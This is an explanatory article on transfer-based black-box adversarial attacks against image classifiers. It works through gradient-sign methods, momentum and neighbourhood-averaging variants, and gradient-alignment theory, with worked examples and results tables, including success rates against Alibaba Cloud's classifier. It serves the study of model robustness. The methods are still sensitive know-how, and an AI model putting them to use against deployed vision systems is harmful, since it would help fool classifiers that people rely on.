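# Gradient modification in transferable black-box attacks on image classifiers

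## How a transfer attack turns a gradient into a perturbation

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but that an image classifier puts in the wrong class. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and showed that an alteration computed for one network often fooled another. On handwritten digits, alterations computed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units made a second network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, misclassify 20.3% of the images. Alterations computed for the second network made the first misclassify 6.6%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network.

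In a transfer attack, the attacker uses one classifier, the surrogate model, to compute a small change to an image, called the perturbation. The attacker then submits the changed image to a second classifier, the target model, whose gradients and weights the attacker cannot access. (Many papers call the two models "substitute" and "victim".) Transferability is how often a perturbation made on the surrogate also fools the target. Most transfer attacks compute the perturbation from a gradient, a list of derivatives that gives the direction to change each pixel to make the surrogate do worse. The raw gradient fits the surrogate too closely, so researchers have proposed dozens of ways to modify it to make the perturbation work on other models too.

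A white-box attacker has the target's weights and can compute gradients on it directly, but a black-box attacker can't. Some black-box attacks send the target many images and work from the scores or labels it returns. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a survey and benchmark, points out that a transfer attack needs no queries. Experiments usually still give the attacker an advantage by training the surrogate and the target on the same images, typically ImageNet. The benchmark in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) does this too. An attacker who doesn't know the target's training data faces a harder problem than these experiments pose.

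The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the attacker may make to any pixel value. Pixel values in an ordinary image file run from 0 to 255, and most studies set ε at 16 or 8 of those levels, written 16/255 or 8/255. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept to 16 or less because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. This kind of limit, called a max-norm or $\ell_\infty$ limit, applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can change every pixel in the image.

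The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of perturbed images that the target misclassifies. For $N$ images, with $f$ the target, $x_i^{adv}$ a perturbed image and $y_i$ its true class,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f(x_i^{adv}) \neq y_i\right].$$

This counts every wrong answer, including those the target would have given on the original image. Li and colleagues avoid this by using 5,000 images that all their target models classify correctly. They also put each perturbed image through the target's normal resizing and cropping, which many earlier papers had skipped. Under one basic attack, this preprocessing raised the targets' average accuracy slightly, from 86.16% to 87.79%.

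### One step of the attack

A classifier's loss measures how wrong the classifier is on an image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, $-\log p(y \mid x)$, which is low when the classifier gives the true class $y$ a high probability. Training uses the derivative of the loss with respect to the weights to adjust them so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss, using the input gradient, $g = \nabla_x L(f(x), y)$, where $f$ is the surrogate. This gradient has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

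*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as linear near the image. A perturbation $\delta$ then raises the loss by about $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, each term is largest when $\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$, so FGSM shifts every pixel value by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This raises the loss by about $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The increase can be large even when the changes are too small to see, because every pixel value contributes to the sum, and a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values.

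For a linear classifier, the straight-line approximation is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM with ε at a quarter of the pixel range raised the error rate to 99%. The loss of a deep network is curved, so the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss after pixels change by sixteen levels.

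Kurakin and colleagues took smaller steps and recomputed the gradient after each one. They named this the basic iterative method, and most later papers call it I-FGSM. With step size α, one iteration is

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{x_t} L(f(x_t), y)\right)\right\}, \qquad x_0 = x.$$

Spelled out, the attacker

1. runs the current image through the surrogate and computes the loss against the true class;
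2. runs the backward pass from the loss down to the pixels, which gives the input gradient;
3. takes a sign step, moving every pixel by α in the direction of its gradient's sign;
4. clips the result, so that each pixel stays within ε of its original value and inside the valid range of 0 to 255.

A variant called PGD starts from a random point within the perturbation budget instead of the original image. Both versions are untargeted, so they succeed if the classifier predicts any wrong class. A targeted attack picks a class in advance and lowers the loss for that class.

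Step sizes vary between papers. Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6/255 with a budget of 16/255, so a pixel reaches the limit only if it moves the same way at every step, and clipping to the budget never has any effect. Li and colleagues take 100 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255, so a pixel can reach the limit after eight steps. Clipping then holds it there until its gradient changes sign.

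If three pixels have values 100, 200 and 254 and the gradient at them is (0.8, −0.05, 0.02), the gradient's signs are (+1, −1, +1). A step of 1.6/255 along these signs changes the values to 101.6, 198.4 and 255.6, and clipping reduces the last to 255. The first gradient entry is forty times the third, but both pixels move by the same distance before clipping. Under a linear approximation, the first pixel accounts for 92% of the expected increase in the loss and the third for about 2%.

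The sign discards magnitude, so multiplying the third entry by twenty, from 0.02 to 0.4, doesn't change the step. Shifting it from 0.02 to −0.01 is a much smaller change, but it moves the pixel down instead of up. In plain I-FGSM, a modification that leaves every entry nonzero changes the step only where it flips a sign, and the entries near zero are the easiest to flip. Magnitudes matter again when the attacker adds several gradients before taking the sign, as attacks with momentum do across steps, because a large entry from one gradient can then outweigh small entries of the opposite sign from the others.

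An attacker could keep the gradient's magnitudes. The 2017 survey *Adversarial Examples* describes a "fast gradient value" method that adds the raw gradient to the image. It doesn't constrain individual pixels and can produce larger local differences. Under a max-norm budget, it would also leave most of the allowed change unused. If the example is scaled so that the first pixel moves by 1.6 levels, the third moves by 0.04.

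### What the backward pass runs through

Backpropagation applies the chain rule, starting from the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output and multiplying by each layer's derivative, from the last layer to the first, until it reaches the pixels. Replacing the derivative at one layer can change every gradient between that layer and the image without changing the network's prediction on a given image. Which derivatives are worth replacing depends on the architecture.

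A convolutional network (CNN) slides small grids of weights across the image. Each grid responds to one local pattern, such as an edge, and its responses form a map, or channel. Later layers do the same to the maps. The ReLU, a function applied between convolutions, keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Its derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so during backpropagation it blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. Max-pooling, which shrinks a map by keeping the largest value in each small window, also blocks the gradient to every value in the window except the largest.

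ResNet-50, the CNN that serves as the surrogate in many transfer experiments, consists mostly of residual blocks. Each block has two parallel paths and adds their outputs. The skip connection copies the signal, and the residual branch transforms it. In the simplified form that Wang and colleagues give, with $\sigma$ for the ReLU and $W$ for the weights,

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + W_{i+1}^{\top}\,\sigma(W_i^{\top} z_i).$$

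The derivative of the block's output with respect to its input is therefore 1 plus the derivative of the branch (strictly, the identity matrix plus a matrix). Call the branch derivatives of two successive blocks $a$ and $b$. Backpropagating through both blocks multiplies the gradient by $(1+a)(1+b) = 1 + a + b + ab$. The four terms correspond to four routes: one through the skip connections alone, two through a single branch, and one through both branches. Multiplying $a$ and $b$ by a factor below 1 gives less weight to the routes through branches, without changing the forward computation.

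A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches, commonly 196 squares of 16 × 16 pixels for a 224 × 224 image, and represents each patch with a vector called a token. The coordinates of a token are called its channels. The tokens then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

Attention mixes information between tokens. From the tokens the network computes three matrices, $Q$, $K$ and $V$, by multiplying with learned weights, and it outputs

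$$Z = AV, \qquad A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(QK^{\top}/\sqrt{d}\right),$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors in $Q$ and $K$. Row by row, $A$ holds the weights with which each token draws on all the others. On the way back, the gradient can reach the tokens through the values $V$ or through the weights $A$. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part applies one small network to each token separately, which mixes channels and keeps tokens apart. Both parts have a skip connection around them, so the "1 plus the branch" derivative of the residual block turns up here as well.

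Inside a ViT, the gradient is a matrix with a row for each token and a column for each channel. An attacker can scale down or remove individual rows or columns, or block the gradient from flowing through $A$ entirely.

### Where the gradient can be changed

In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, ten sign steps of I-FGSM on a ResNet-50 produce perturbations that fool the same ResNet-50 on 99.6% of images, but fool a ViT, which has a different architecture, on only 7.5%. The 7.5% may overstate the attack's success, since it includes images that the ViT misclassifies even without the perturbation.

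A gradient edit is any change to the gradient between the computation of the loss and the update of the image. During the backward pass, the attacker can alter the derivative of a ReLU, a residual branch, an attention map or a token. This takes little extra computation, but the surrogate must contain that component. After the backward pass, the attacker can reweight or smooth the input gradient regardless of the surrogate's architecture. The attacker can also combine gradients from earlier steps or from images close to the current one. Past gradients have already been computed, but each nearby image requires another forward and backward pass. An ensemble attack combines gradients from several surrogates, which requires running them all.

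Researchers usually test an edit on top of a base attack, most often MI-FGSM, which is I-FGSM with momentum. The base attack supplies the steps and the clipping, and the edit changes the gradient used in the steps.

Two other families of methods pursue the same goal by changing the image or the surrogate network. Input transformations resize, shuffle or mix the image before the forward pass, so the backward pass computes the exact gradient of the loss on the transformed image. Retraining changes the surrogate's weights, so the backward pass computes the exact gradient for a different network. Editing the backward pass leaves the image and weights unchanged, but the resulting vector is generally no longer the true gradient of the surrogate's loss.

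Published surveys group these methods differently, which makes their category scores hard to interpret. *Benchmarking Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) puts both momentum and the rescaling of token gradients in a category called "gradient editing". Wang and colleagues separate those two and put backward-pass edits in a "model-related" group with retrained surrogates, so a high score in that group may have nothing to do with the edits. Li and colleagues group momentum with the input transformations.

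Some methods fall between input transformations and gradient edits. Averaging gradients over slightly noisy copies of an image combines nearby gradients, yet Li and colleagues count adding the noise as an input augmentation. To use translation, an attacker can shift the image by a few pixels in various directions and take gradients on the shifted copies, or can approximate the result by blurring the gradient of the unshifted image, which takes much less computation. Both procedures are called TI-FGSM, although the first transforms the input and the second edits the gradient. Li and colleagues shifted the images in their benchmark because this worked better than the blur.

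## Why a gradient from one model works on another

The linear approximation behind FGSM also gives the effect of a step on a second model. Let $g_s$ be the surrogate's input gradient at some image and $g_t$ the target's. A sign step of size ε on the surrogate changes the target's loss by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon \sum_i g_{t,i}\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{s,i}).$$

Changing a pixel adds $\varepsilon|g_{t,i}|$ to the target's loss if the two gradients have the same sign there, and subtracts that amount if the signs differ. The total can't exceed $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_{t,i}|$, the increase a white-box attacker would get from one step of the same size.

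Suppose the surrogate's gradient at three pixels is again (0.8, −0.05, 0.02), and the target's is (0.1, 0.4, 0.3). The raw step raises the surrogate's loss by 0.87ε, so it looks effective to the attacker, but it changes the target's loss by ε(0.1 − 0.4 + 0.3), which is zero. Reversing the second sign raises the target's loss by 0.8ε, the maximum, and reduces the expected increase in the surrogate's loss only to 0.77ε.

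So an edit helps when it corrects signs on pixels that strongly affect the target's loss. Reversing the third sign instead of the second would lower that loss by 0.6ε, making the target more confident in the right answer. Both entries are small on the surrogate, and the attacker cannot tell from $g_s$ which one has the wrong sign. Every gradient edit therefore depends on an assumption from outside $g_s$, for instance that a certain layer adds mostly noise specific to the surrogate.

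If $p$ is the share of $\sum_i |g_{t,i}|$ that lies on pixels where the signs agree, the increase is $(2p-1)$ times the white-box maximum. In the example, $p$ is 0.5 before the edit and 1 after it. Even $p = 0.55$ gives the attacker a tenth of the white-box maximum.

### Gradient alignment and the choice of surrogate

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, made the same linear approximation for several kinds of perturbation limit. When the limit applies to the perturbation's Euclidean length, the best perturbation points along $g_s$ itself. The target's loss then rises by a fraction of the white-box maximum equal to

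$$R = \frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\lVert g_s\rVert_2\,\lVert g_t\rVert_2},$$

the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. This is the usual measure of gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

The cosine is only a rough guide to how well a sign step works, because an edit can change the step's effect a lot while barely changing the cosine. In the three-pixel example, the edit raises the cosine from 0.16 to 0.26, and the step goes from having no effect to having the maximum effect.

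The derivation also shows that transfer depends on the size of the target's gradient, whatever surrogate the attacker uses. Demontis and colleagues added a third quantity, the variability of the surrogate's loss, which is how much the loss at a given point changes after retraining on a fresh sample of the same data. If the loss has many local maxima that depend on the training sample, the attack may climb towards one that the target's loss doesn't have.

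The experiments used images of handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 to train each target and a separate 5,900 to train each surrogate. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression and small fully connected networks, each in a strongly regularised (low-complexity) and a weakly regularised (high-complexity) version. Over ten repetitions, attacks from low-complexity surrogates transferred better for every type of classifier that can be attacked by gradient, with p-values below 0.05. The losses of these surrogates also varied less, and their attacks still worked with only 20% of the surrogate training data. The alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients correlated significantly with the ratio of the target's error under the transfer attack to its error under a white-box attack.

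A second experiment, in which the attacker adds up to 30 features to Android malware to get it past a detector, gave broadly the same results. Neither experiment attacked a CNN or a ViT, and both involved only two classes, so they are better evidence for the general argument than for specific numbers on ImageNet.

### Where the first-order argument fails

The linear approximation drops a curvature term. With $s$ for the vector of signs and $H_t$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the target's loss,

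$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon\, g_t \cdot s + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\, s^{\top} H_t\, s.$$

Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 multiplies the first term by four and the second by sixteen. The second term can have either sign, so it can help or hurt the attack. Demontis and colleagues point out that the approximation may still hold for large perturbations if the loss has little curvature, as with strongly regularised models. It is not guaranteed to hold for undefended deep networks at 16/255.

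In an iterative attack, the total gain also depends on how well the two models' gradient signs agree along the whole path determined by the surrogate's gradients. Most published cosine similarities are measured on unperturbed images, where the path starts.

A higher loss also doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. If the probability of the true class falls from 0.95 to 0.6, the cross-entropy rises tenfold, but the classifier is still right. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such a perturbation a "pseudo-attack" in *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training*. The first-order argument applies to changes in loss, so it doesn't directly predict the attack success rate, which measures how often the answer changes.

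### Smoothness against similarity

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, studied how alignment and curvature act together in image networks. They started from an odd finding about adversarial training, which trains a model on perturbed images so that it resists such perturbations. Mildly adversarially trained models make better surrogates than ordinary models, but strongly trained ones often don't. Against Alibaba Cloud's image classifier at 8/255, attacks from their ordinary surrogate succeeded 18.6% of the time, compared with 35.0% for a mildly trained surrogate and 15.6% for a strongly trained one.

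Their explanation is a trade-off between smoothness and gradient similarity. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother. They measure this by the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of its loss, averaged over images. A small value means the gradient changes slowly as the pixels change, so a direction computed at the original image stays useful further from it. But the same training makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary targets. Smoothness improves quickly at first and then levels off, while similarity keeps falling.

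They also proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer, which rises with both quantities. The bound uses the lowest similarity over all images, but the experiments use the average, so they don't test the bound directly.

The next table gives results for PGD attacks that use ResNet-18 surrogates against a VGG16, another CNN. All the models were trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. An input-gradient penalty adds the length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss. A Jacobian penalty instead adds the size of the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its input. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) searches for weights at which the loss stays low when the weights shift slightly.

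| Surrogate's training | Cosine with VGG16 | ASR at 4/255 | ASR at 8/255 | ASR at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Jacobian penalty | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% | 98.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

Even the ordinary surrogate, with a cosine of only 0.141, fools the VGG16 on most images at 8/255. The surrogates with higher cosines beat the input-gradient penalty by around nine points or more at 4/255, but this advantage disappears at 16/255.

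The correlations across all their training methods follow the same pattern. For the VGG16 on CIFAR-10, the correlation between similarity and ASR fell from 0.924 at 4/255 to 0.816 at 16/255, while the correlation between smoothness and ASR rose from 0.614 to 0.774. Zhang and colleagues reason that direction at the starting point matters most when the perturbation budget is small, and that a larger budget requires the direction to hold over a longer distance. The trend was weaker on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where the correlation for similarity fell only from 0.859 to 0.853 with a DenseNet-121 (a CNN) as the target. Some of the decline on CIFAR-10 may also be a ceiling effect, since success rates close to 100% leave little variation for similarity to explain.

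Similarity and smoothness together accounted for 69% to 92% of the variance in attack success rate, depending on the target and the perturbation budget, but neither is enough by itself. The input-gradient penalty produces smoother surrogates than SAM on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Yet SAM gave higher success rates in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10 and lower rates in 11 of 12 on ImageNette.

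Gradient similarity also depends on how the target was trained. Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels. A surrogate trained with mixup had a gradient cosine similarity of 0.035 with an ordinary VGG16 but 0.160 with a VGG16 also trained with mixup. The ordinary surrogate's similarity to the mixup-trained VGG16 was 0.038. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the training data, which they say makes the models' gradients point in different directions. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained can't exploit the match, and Zhang and colleagues found ordinary data the safer choice on average.

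### Does raising alignment cause transfer?

For one small step with the target's gradient held fixed, better sign agreement on the pixels where that gradient is large must raise the target's loss more. Experiments are needed to show whether the cosine at the original image still drives success after ten steps and a change of 16/255, and the existing evidence is mostly correlational. Demontis and colleagues compared models without changing them. Zhang and colleagues retrained the surrogate, but most of their interventions changed several properties at once. SAM, for example, raised the cosine by 0.055 and the success rate on VGG16 at 8/255 by 23 points, but it also made the surrogate smoother.

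Two of their interventions separate the factors somewhat better. The input-gradient penalty left the cosine with VGG16 almost unchanged (0.139, against 0.141 without it) but raised success at 8/255 from 71.4% to 93.2%, so an attack can improve greatly without better alignment at the original image. Label smoothing, which trains on softened labels instead of a single certain answer, made the surrogate smoother, which should have helped. But it also lowered the cosine by 0.094, and success fell to 44.8% at the mildest setting. This is reasonable evidence that losing alignment reduces success, although label smoothing may have had other effects that nobody measured.

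All of this concerns retrained surrogates. A gradient edit leaves the surrogate's weights unchanged, which would allow a cleaner test. A researcher with both models could compare the surrogate's gradient, before and after the edit, with the target's gradient at every point on the attack's path, then check whether the images with the largest gains in sign agreement are the ones that newly fool the target. An attacker can't do this without the target's gradients. A higher success rate alone doesn't establish that an edit worked by improving alignment, even if the edit was proposed for that reason.

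### Between CNNs and vision transformers

Ma, Li and colleagues claim in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks* that integrated gradients are more alike across models than ordinary gradients. An integrated gradient is the average gradient over a series of images between a black image and the real one, multiplied by the difference between the two images. Their evidence is a set of pictures in which two CNNs and two ViTs highlight roughly the same regions of one photograph. They report no cosine similarity or other similarity score.

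They also offer a theoretical reason, "implementation invariance", which means that two networks that give identical outputs for every image have identical integrated gradients, even if they are built differently. This is true, but ordinary gradients have the same property, since functions with the same outputs everywhere have the same derivatives, so it can't explain why integrated gradients would transfer better.

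Integrated gradients did make the attack more successful in tests. With Inception-v4, a CNN, as the surrogate and a large ViT as the target, using them in place of ordinary gradients raised the success rate of an iterative attack with momentum from 16.8% to 50.3%. Each step averaged 20 gradients, while the ordinary attack used one, so the averaging could explain the gain without any special similarity between architectures.

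Training may matter as much as architecture. ViTs usually train on heavily augmented images, including mixup, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this makes them worse surrogates. They compared a standard ViT-B/16 with a version trained with SAM, using PGD at 16/255 against six CNNs. Success rates ranged from 23.8% to 50.0% for the standard model and from 40.5% to 75.2% for the SAM version, which did better on every target. The SAM version was also trained from scratch, without the standard model's pre-training and image mixing, so the comparison doesn't isolate which change helped, but it does show that architecture alone doesn't determine how well attacks transfer from a ViT.

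Wei and colleagues measured how much the average length of the input gradient varies between batches of CIFAR-10 images, relative to its mean. The figure was 0.345 for a ViT-B/16, 0.268 for a DenseNet-121 and 0.247 for a ResNet-18. They interpreted this as a sign that the ViT's gradients are noisier. But the measure describes only gradient length within one model, so it doesn't show whether a ViT's gradient points in the same direction as a CNN's. An attack that uses a sign step also discards length.

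Transfer between ViTs and CNNs is also asymmetric. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, ordinary momentum attacks from three ViTs fooled CNNs on 49% to 52% of images on average, while attacks from three CNNs fooled ViTs on 22% to 30%. The models differed between the two directions, so the gap is only a rough indication. But the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the surrogate, so something else must contribute to a gap like this, such as the curvature of each loss or the target's initial confidence.

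Even without curvature, a sign step can transfer better in one direction than the other, because the target's gradient determines how much each pixel's change affects the loss. In the three-pixel example, an attacker who holds the model with gradient (0.1, 0.4, 0.3) increases all three pixels, which raises the other model's loss by 0.77ε out of a possible 0.87ε. The original attack, in the opposite direction, gained nothing, although the cosine between the gradients is 0.16 in both cases.

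## Averaging gradients over past steps and nearby images

An attacker can only guess from the gradient's stability which of the surrogate's gradient signs are wrong for the target. Parts of the gradient that change sharply between two nearly identical images probably reflect the details of that one network, while parts that stay the same are more likely to appear in other models. Averaging $N$ independent gradient samples keeps the stable parts and reduces random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$, but it can't remove an error that the surrogate makes consistently across the whole neighbourhood.

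The number of gradients per step is a fair measure of an attack's cost. I-FGSM uses one.

### Momentum

The cheapest average reuses gradients from earlier steps. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, introduced MI-FGSM, which keeps a running sum:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t, y)}{\lVert \nabla_x L(x_t, y)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

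The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the old sum is kept at each step, and $g_0$ is zero. Dividing each gradient by the sum of its absolute values puts all the gradients on the same scale. Without this, later gradients would tend to dominate, because the cross-entropy gradient is small while the surrogate assigns high probability to the correct class and grows as the attack begins to succeed. MI-FGSM still needs only one gradient per step.

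Suppose the normalised gradients at two pixels are (0.5, 0.5) at the first step and (0.5, −0.5) at the second. With $\mu = 1$, the sum after the second step is (1, 0), because the first pixel's gradients add up and the second's cancel. I-FGSM would move the second pixel up and then back down, while MI-FGSM moves it up and then leaves it there, since the sign of zero is zero.

If the gradients kept alternating like this for ten steps, the second pixel would end where it began under I-FGSM but five steps higher under MI-FGSM. The sum at that pixel would alternate between 0.5 and 0, and the sign step turns any positive sum into a full step up. Momentum can therefore enlarge the perturbation as well as steady it, and Dong and colleagues mention this as a possible reason for better transfer.

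"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" explains MI-FGSM's transferability mainly by arguing that the surrogate's loss has poor local maxima that other models don't share, and that a steady direction carries the image past them. The paper also reports that successive updates were more alike under MI-FGSM than under I-FGSM. But MI-FGSM follows a running sum of gradients, and successive sums share most of their terms, so this similarity was almost bound to occur and does little to explain why the attack transfers.

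Varying the number of steps provides better evidence. With Inception-v3 (a CNN) as the surrogate, I-FGSM's success on other models gradually fell as the number of steps rose from one to ten, while MI-FGSM's stayed high. After ten steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 48.8% of images, compared with 22.8% for I-FGSM and 28.2% for single-step FGSM. The best decay factor was about 1, the value that weights all past gradients equally.

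Optimisation researchers call this kind of momentum "heavy-ball", as *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes. A variant due to Nesterov takes the gradient slightly ahead of the current point. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to attacks as NI-FGSM, which computes the new gradient at

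$$x_t^{nes} = x_t + \alpha\,\mu\, g_t$$

and otherwise follows MI-FGSM, again with one gradient per step. If the accumulated direction is about to overshoot, the gradient at the look-ahead point can correct it in advance.

The look-ahead distance depends on how the gradient is normalised. An image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, so dividing by the sum of absolute values gives entries with an average size of 1/268,203. With α at 1.6 levels, the look-ahead at the second step then moves the average value by about 0.000006 of a level, far too little to change the gradient. Dividing by the mean absolute value instead would move it by 1.6 levels. The choice doesn't affect MI-FGSM, which uses only the sign of the accumulated gradient, but it does affect NI-FGSM, whose look-ahead also depends on the gradient's size. Lin and colleagues got clearly higher success rates with NI-FGSM than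 with MI-FGSM at every step count from 4 to 16, so their experiments probably used the larger look-ahead.

### Sampling around the current image

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021) looked ahead along the gradient from the previous step alone instead of the accumulated gradient. This variant, called PI-FGSM, succeeded more often without extra computation.

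Their full method, EMI-FGSM, averages gradients at several points along a line. With $\bar g_{t-1}$ for the previous step's average gradient,

$$\bar g_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L\left(x_t + c_i\,\bar g_{t-1},\, y\right).$$

The coefficients $c_i$ run from −7 to 7, so some sampled images lie ahead of the current one and some behind it. The average of their gradients replaces the single gradient in the momentum sum. With $N = 11$, each step takes 11 gradients. Wang, Lin and colleagues also tried random sampling and sampling along the accumulated momentum, and both worked less well.

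Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, did sample at random. Their attack, VMI-FGSM, draws 20 neighbours by changing each pixel value by up to 1.5 times the budget, or 24 levels for a budget of 16. The neighbours may exceed the budget because the attacker never submits them to the target. The "gradient variance" at $x$ is

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_x L(x_i, y) - \nabla_x L(x, y).$$

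This "variance" is the mean gradient of the neighbours minus the gradient at the centre, not a variance in the statistical sense. Adding it to the gradient at that same centre would give exactly the neighbourhood mean.

But the published algorithm adds the term from the previous step. Writing $\bar g(x)$ for the mean around $x$, the vector that enters the momentum sum is

$$\nabla L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = \bar g(x_{t-1}) + \left[\nabla L(x_t) - \nabla L(x_{t-1})\right].$$

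So the update keeps whatever is peculiar to the current point and subtracts whatever was peculiar to the last one. On its own, this could be noisier than the plain gradient. Momentum repairs most of the damage. With $\mu = 1$ and the normalisation left out, the sum at step $t$ is

$$\nabla L(x_t) + \sum_{s<t} \bar g(x_s),$$

because each raw gradient meets its own correction one step later. Every point except the latest contributes a neighbourhood mean. Normalisation makes the cancellation inexact, since it rescales each step's vector separately.

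Carrying the term over also makes the first step identical to MI-FGSM's. Each step requires 21 gradients, and the 20 computed at sampled neighbours in the final step are never used.

Both 2021 papers tested attacks crafted on Inception-v3 in ten steps with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table averages their success rates over three ordinary CNNs and three adversarially trained ones. The VMI-FGSM figures come from Wang and He, and the others from Wang, Lin and colleagues. The two papers' MI-FGSM results differ by at most one percentage point, so it is reasonable to compare their figures.

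| Attack | Gradients per step | Ordinary CNNs | Adversarially trained CNNs |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 18.3% | 4.1% |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 40.9% | 11.2% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 47.8% | 10.8% |
| PI-FGSM | 1 | 56.1% | 12.0% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 66.7% | 27.2% |

Computing the gradient at a look-ahead point helps against ordinary models but barely helps against adversarially trained ones. VMI-FGSM takes nearly twice as much computation as EMI-FGSM and only matches it against ordinary models, but its success rate against adversarially trained models is ten points higher. This may be because VMI-FGSM samples nearby images by varying each pixel independently, while EMI-FGSM's samples all lie on a single line.

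The gradient relevance attack (GRA), from 2023, also mixes the current gradient with the average gradient at random nearby images, but it gives the current gradient more weight when the two are more similar, as measured by cosine similarity. GRA also shrinks the step at any pixel whose update changes sign, so a pixel that keeps oscillating moves less and less. With 20 neighbours, it needs 21 gradients per step.

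### The case for flat regions

The average of gradients sampled over a neighbourhood estimates the gradient of the mean loss there. Following it leads towards regions where the loss is high throughout, rather than isolated peaks. Several later methods aim for such flat regions directly.

The idea comes from an analogy with training, in which Dong and colleagues compare the perturbed image to a network's weights, the surrogate to the training data and the target to the test data. Transfer then corresponds to generalisation. There is some evidence that networks generalise better when the training loss is flat around their weights. By analogy, a perturbed image should transfer better if the surrogate's loss stays high when the image changes slightly.

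There is also a more direct argument for flat peaks, which is that the loss falls less if the target's peaks are shifted from the surrogate's. Suppose the surrogate's loss has a narrow peak of height 10, which falls by 4 per unit of distance, and a broad peak of height 8, which falls by 1. If the target's loss has the same shape but lies one unit to the side, the attacker gets a loss of 6 on the target from the narrow peak and 7 from the broad one. If the shift is only half a unit, the losses are 8 and 7.5, so the narrow peak is better for the attacker. A broad peak that is lower on the surrogate is therefore better only when the two models differ enough to make up for the difference in height.

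The earlier evidence on smoothness came from retraining the surrogate, which changes its whole loss surface. Here the attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for a flatter region of the same surface.

Penalising gradient norm (PGN), from 2023, measures flatness by the length of the gradient, which is small on a plateau. The attacker maximises

$$L(x) - \lambda\,\lVert \nabla L(x)\rVert_2.$$

Write $g$ for the gradient at $x$ and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives. The gradient of this objective is $g - \lambda H g/\lVert g\rVert$. Nobody could store $H$, which would have 268,203 rows and as many columns, but the attacker needs only its product with one direction, and two gradients are enough to estimate that. Take a step of length $\alpha$ downhill, to $x^* = x - \alpha g/\lVert g\rVert$, and call the gradient there $g^*$. For a small step,

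$$g^* \approx g - \alpha\, H\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad H\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert} \approx \frac{g - g^*}{\alpha}.$$

Substituting this into the objective's gradient gives

$$g - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}(g - g^*) = (1-\delta)\,g + \delta\, g^*, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}.$$

The penalty becomes a weighted average of the gradient $g$ at the point and the gradient $g^*$ slightly downhill from it. If $g$ is (0.8, −0.05) at two pixels, $g^*$ is (0.7, 0.25) and the weight $\delta$ is 0.5, the average is (0.75, 0.10), so the second pixel's value increases instead of decreasing.

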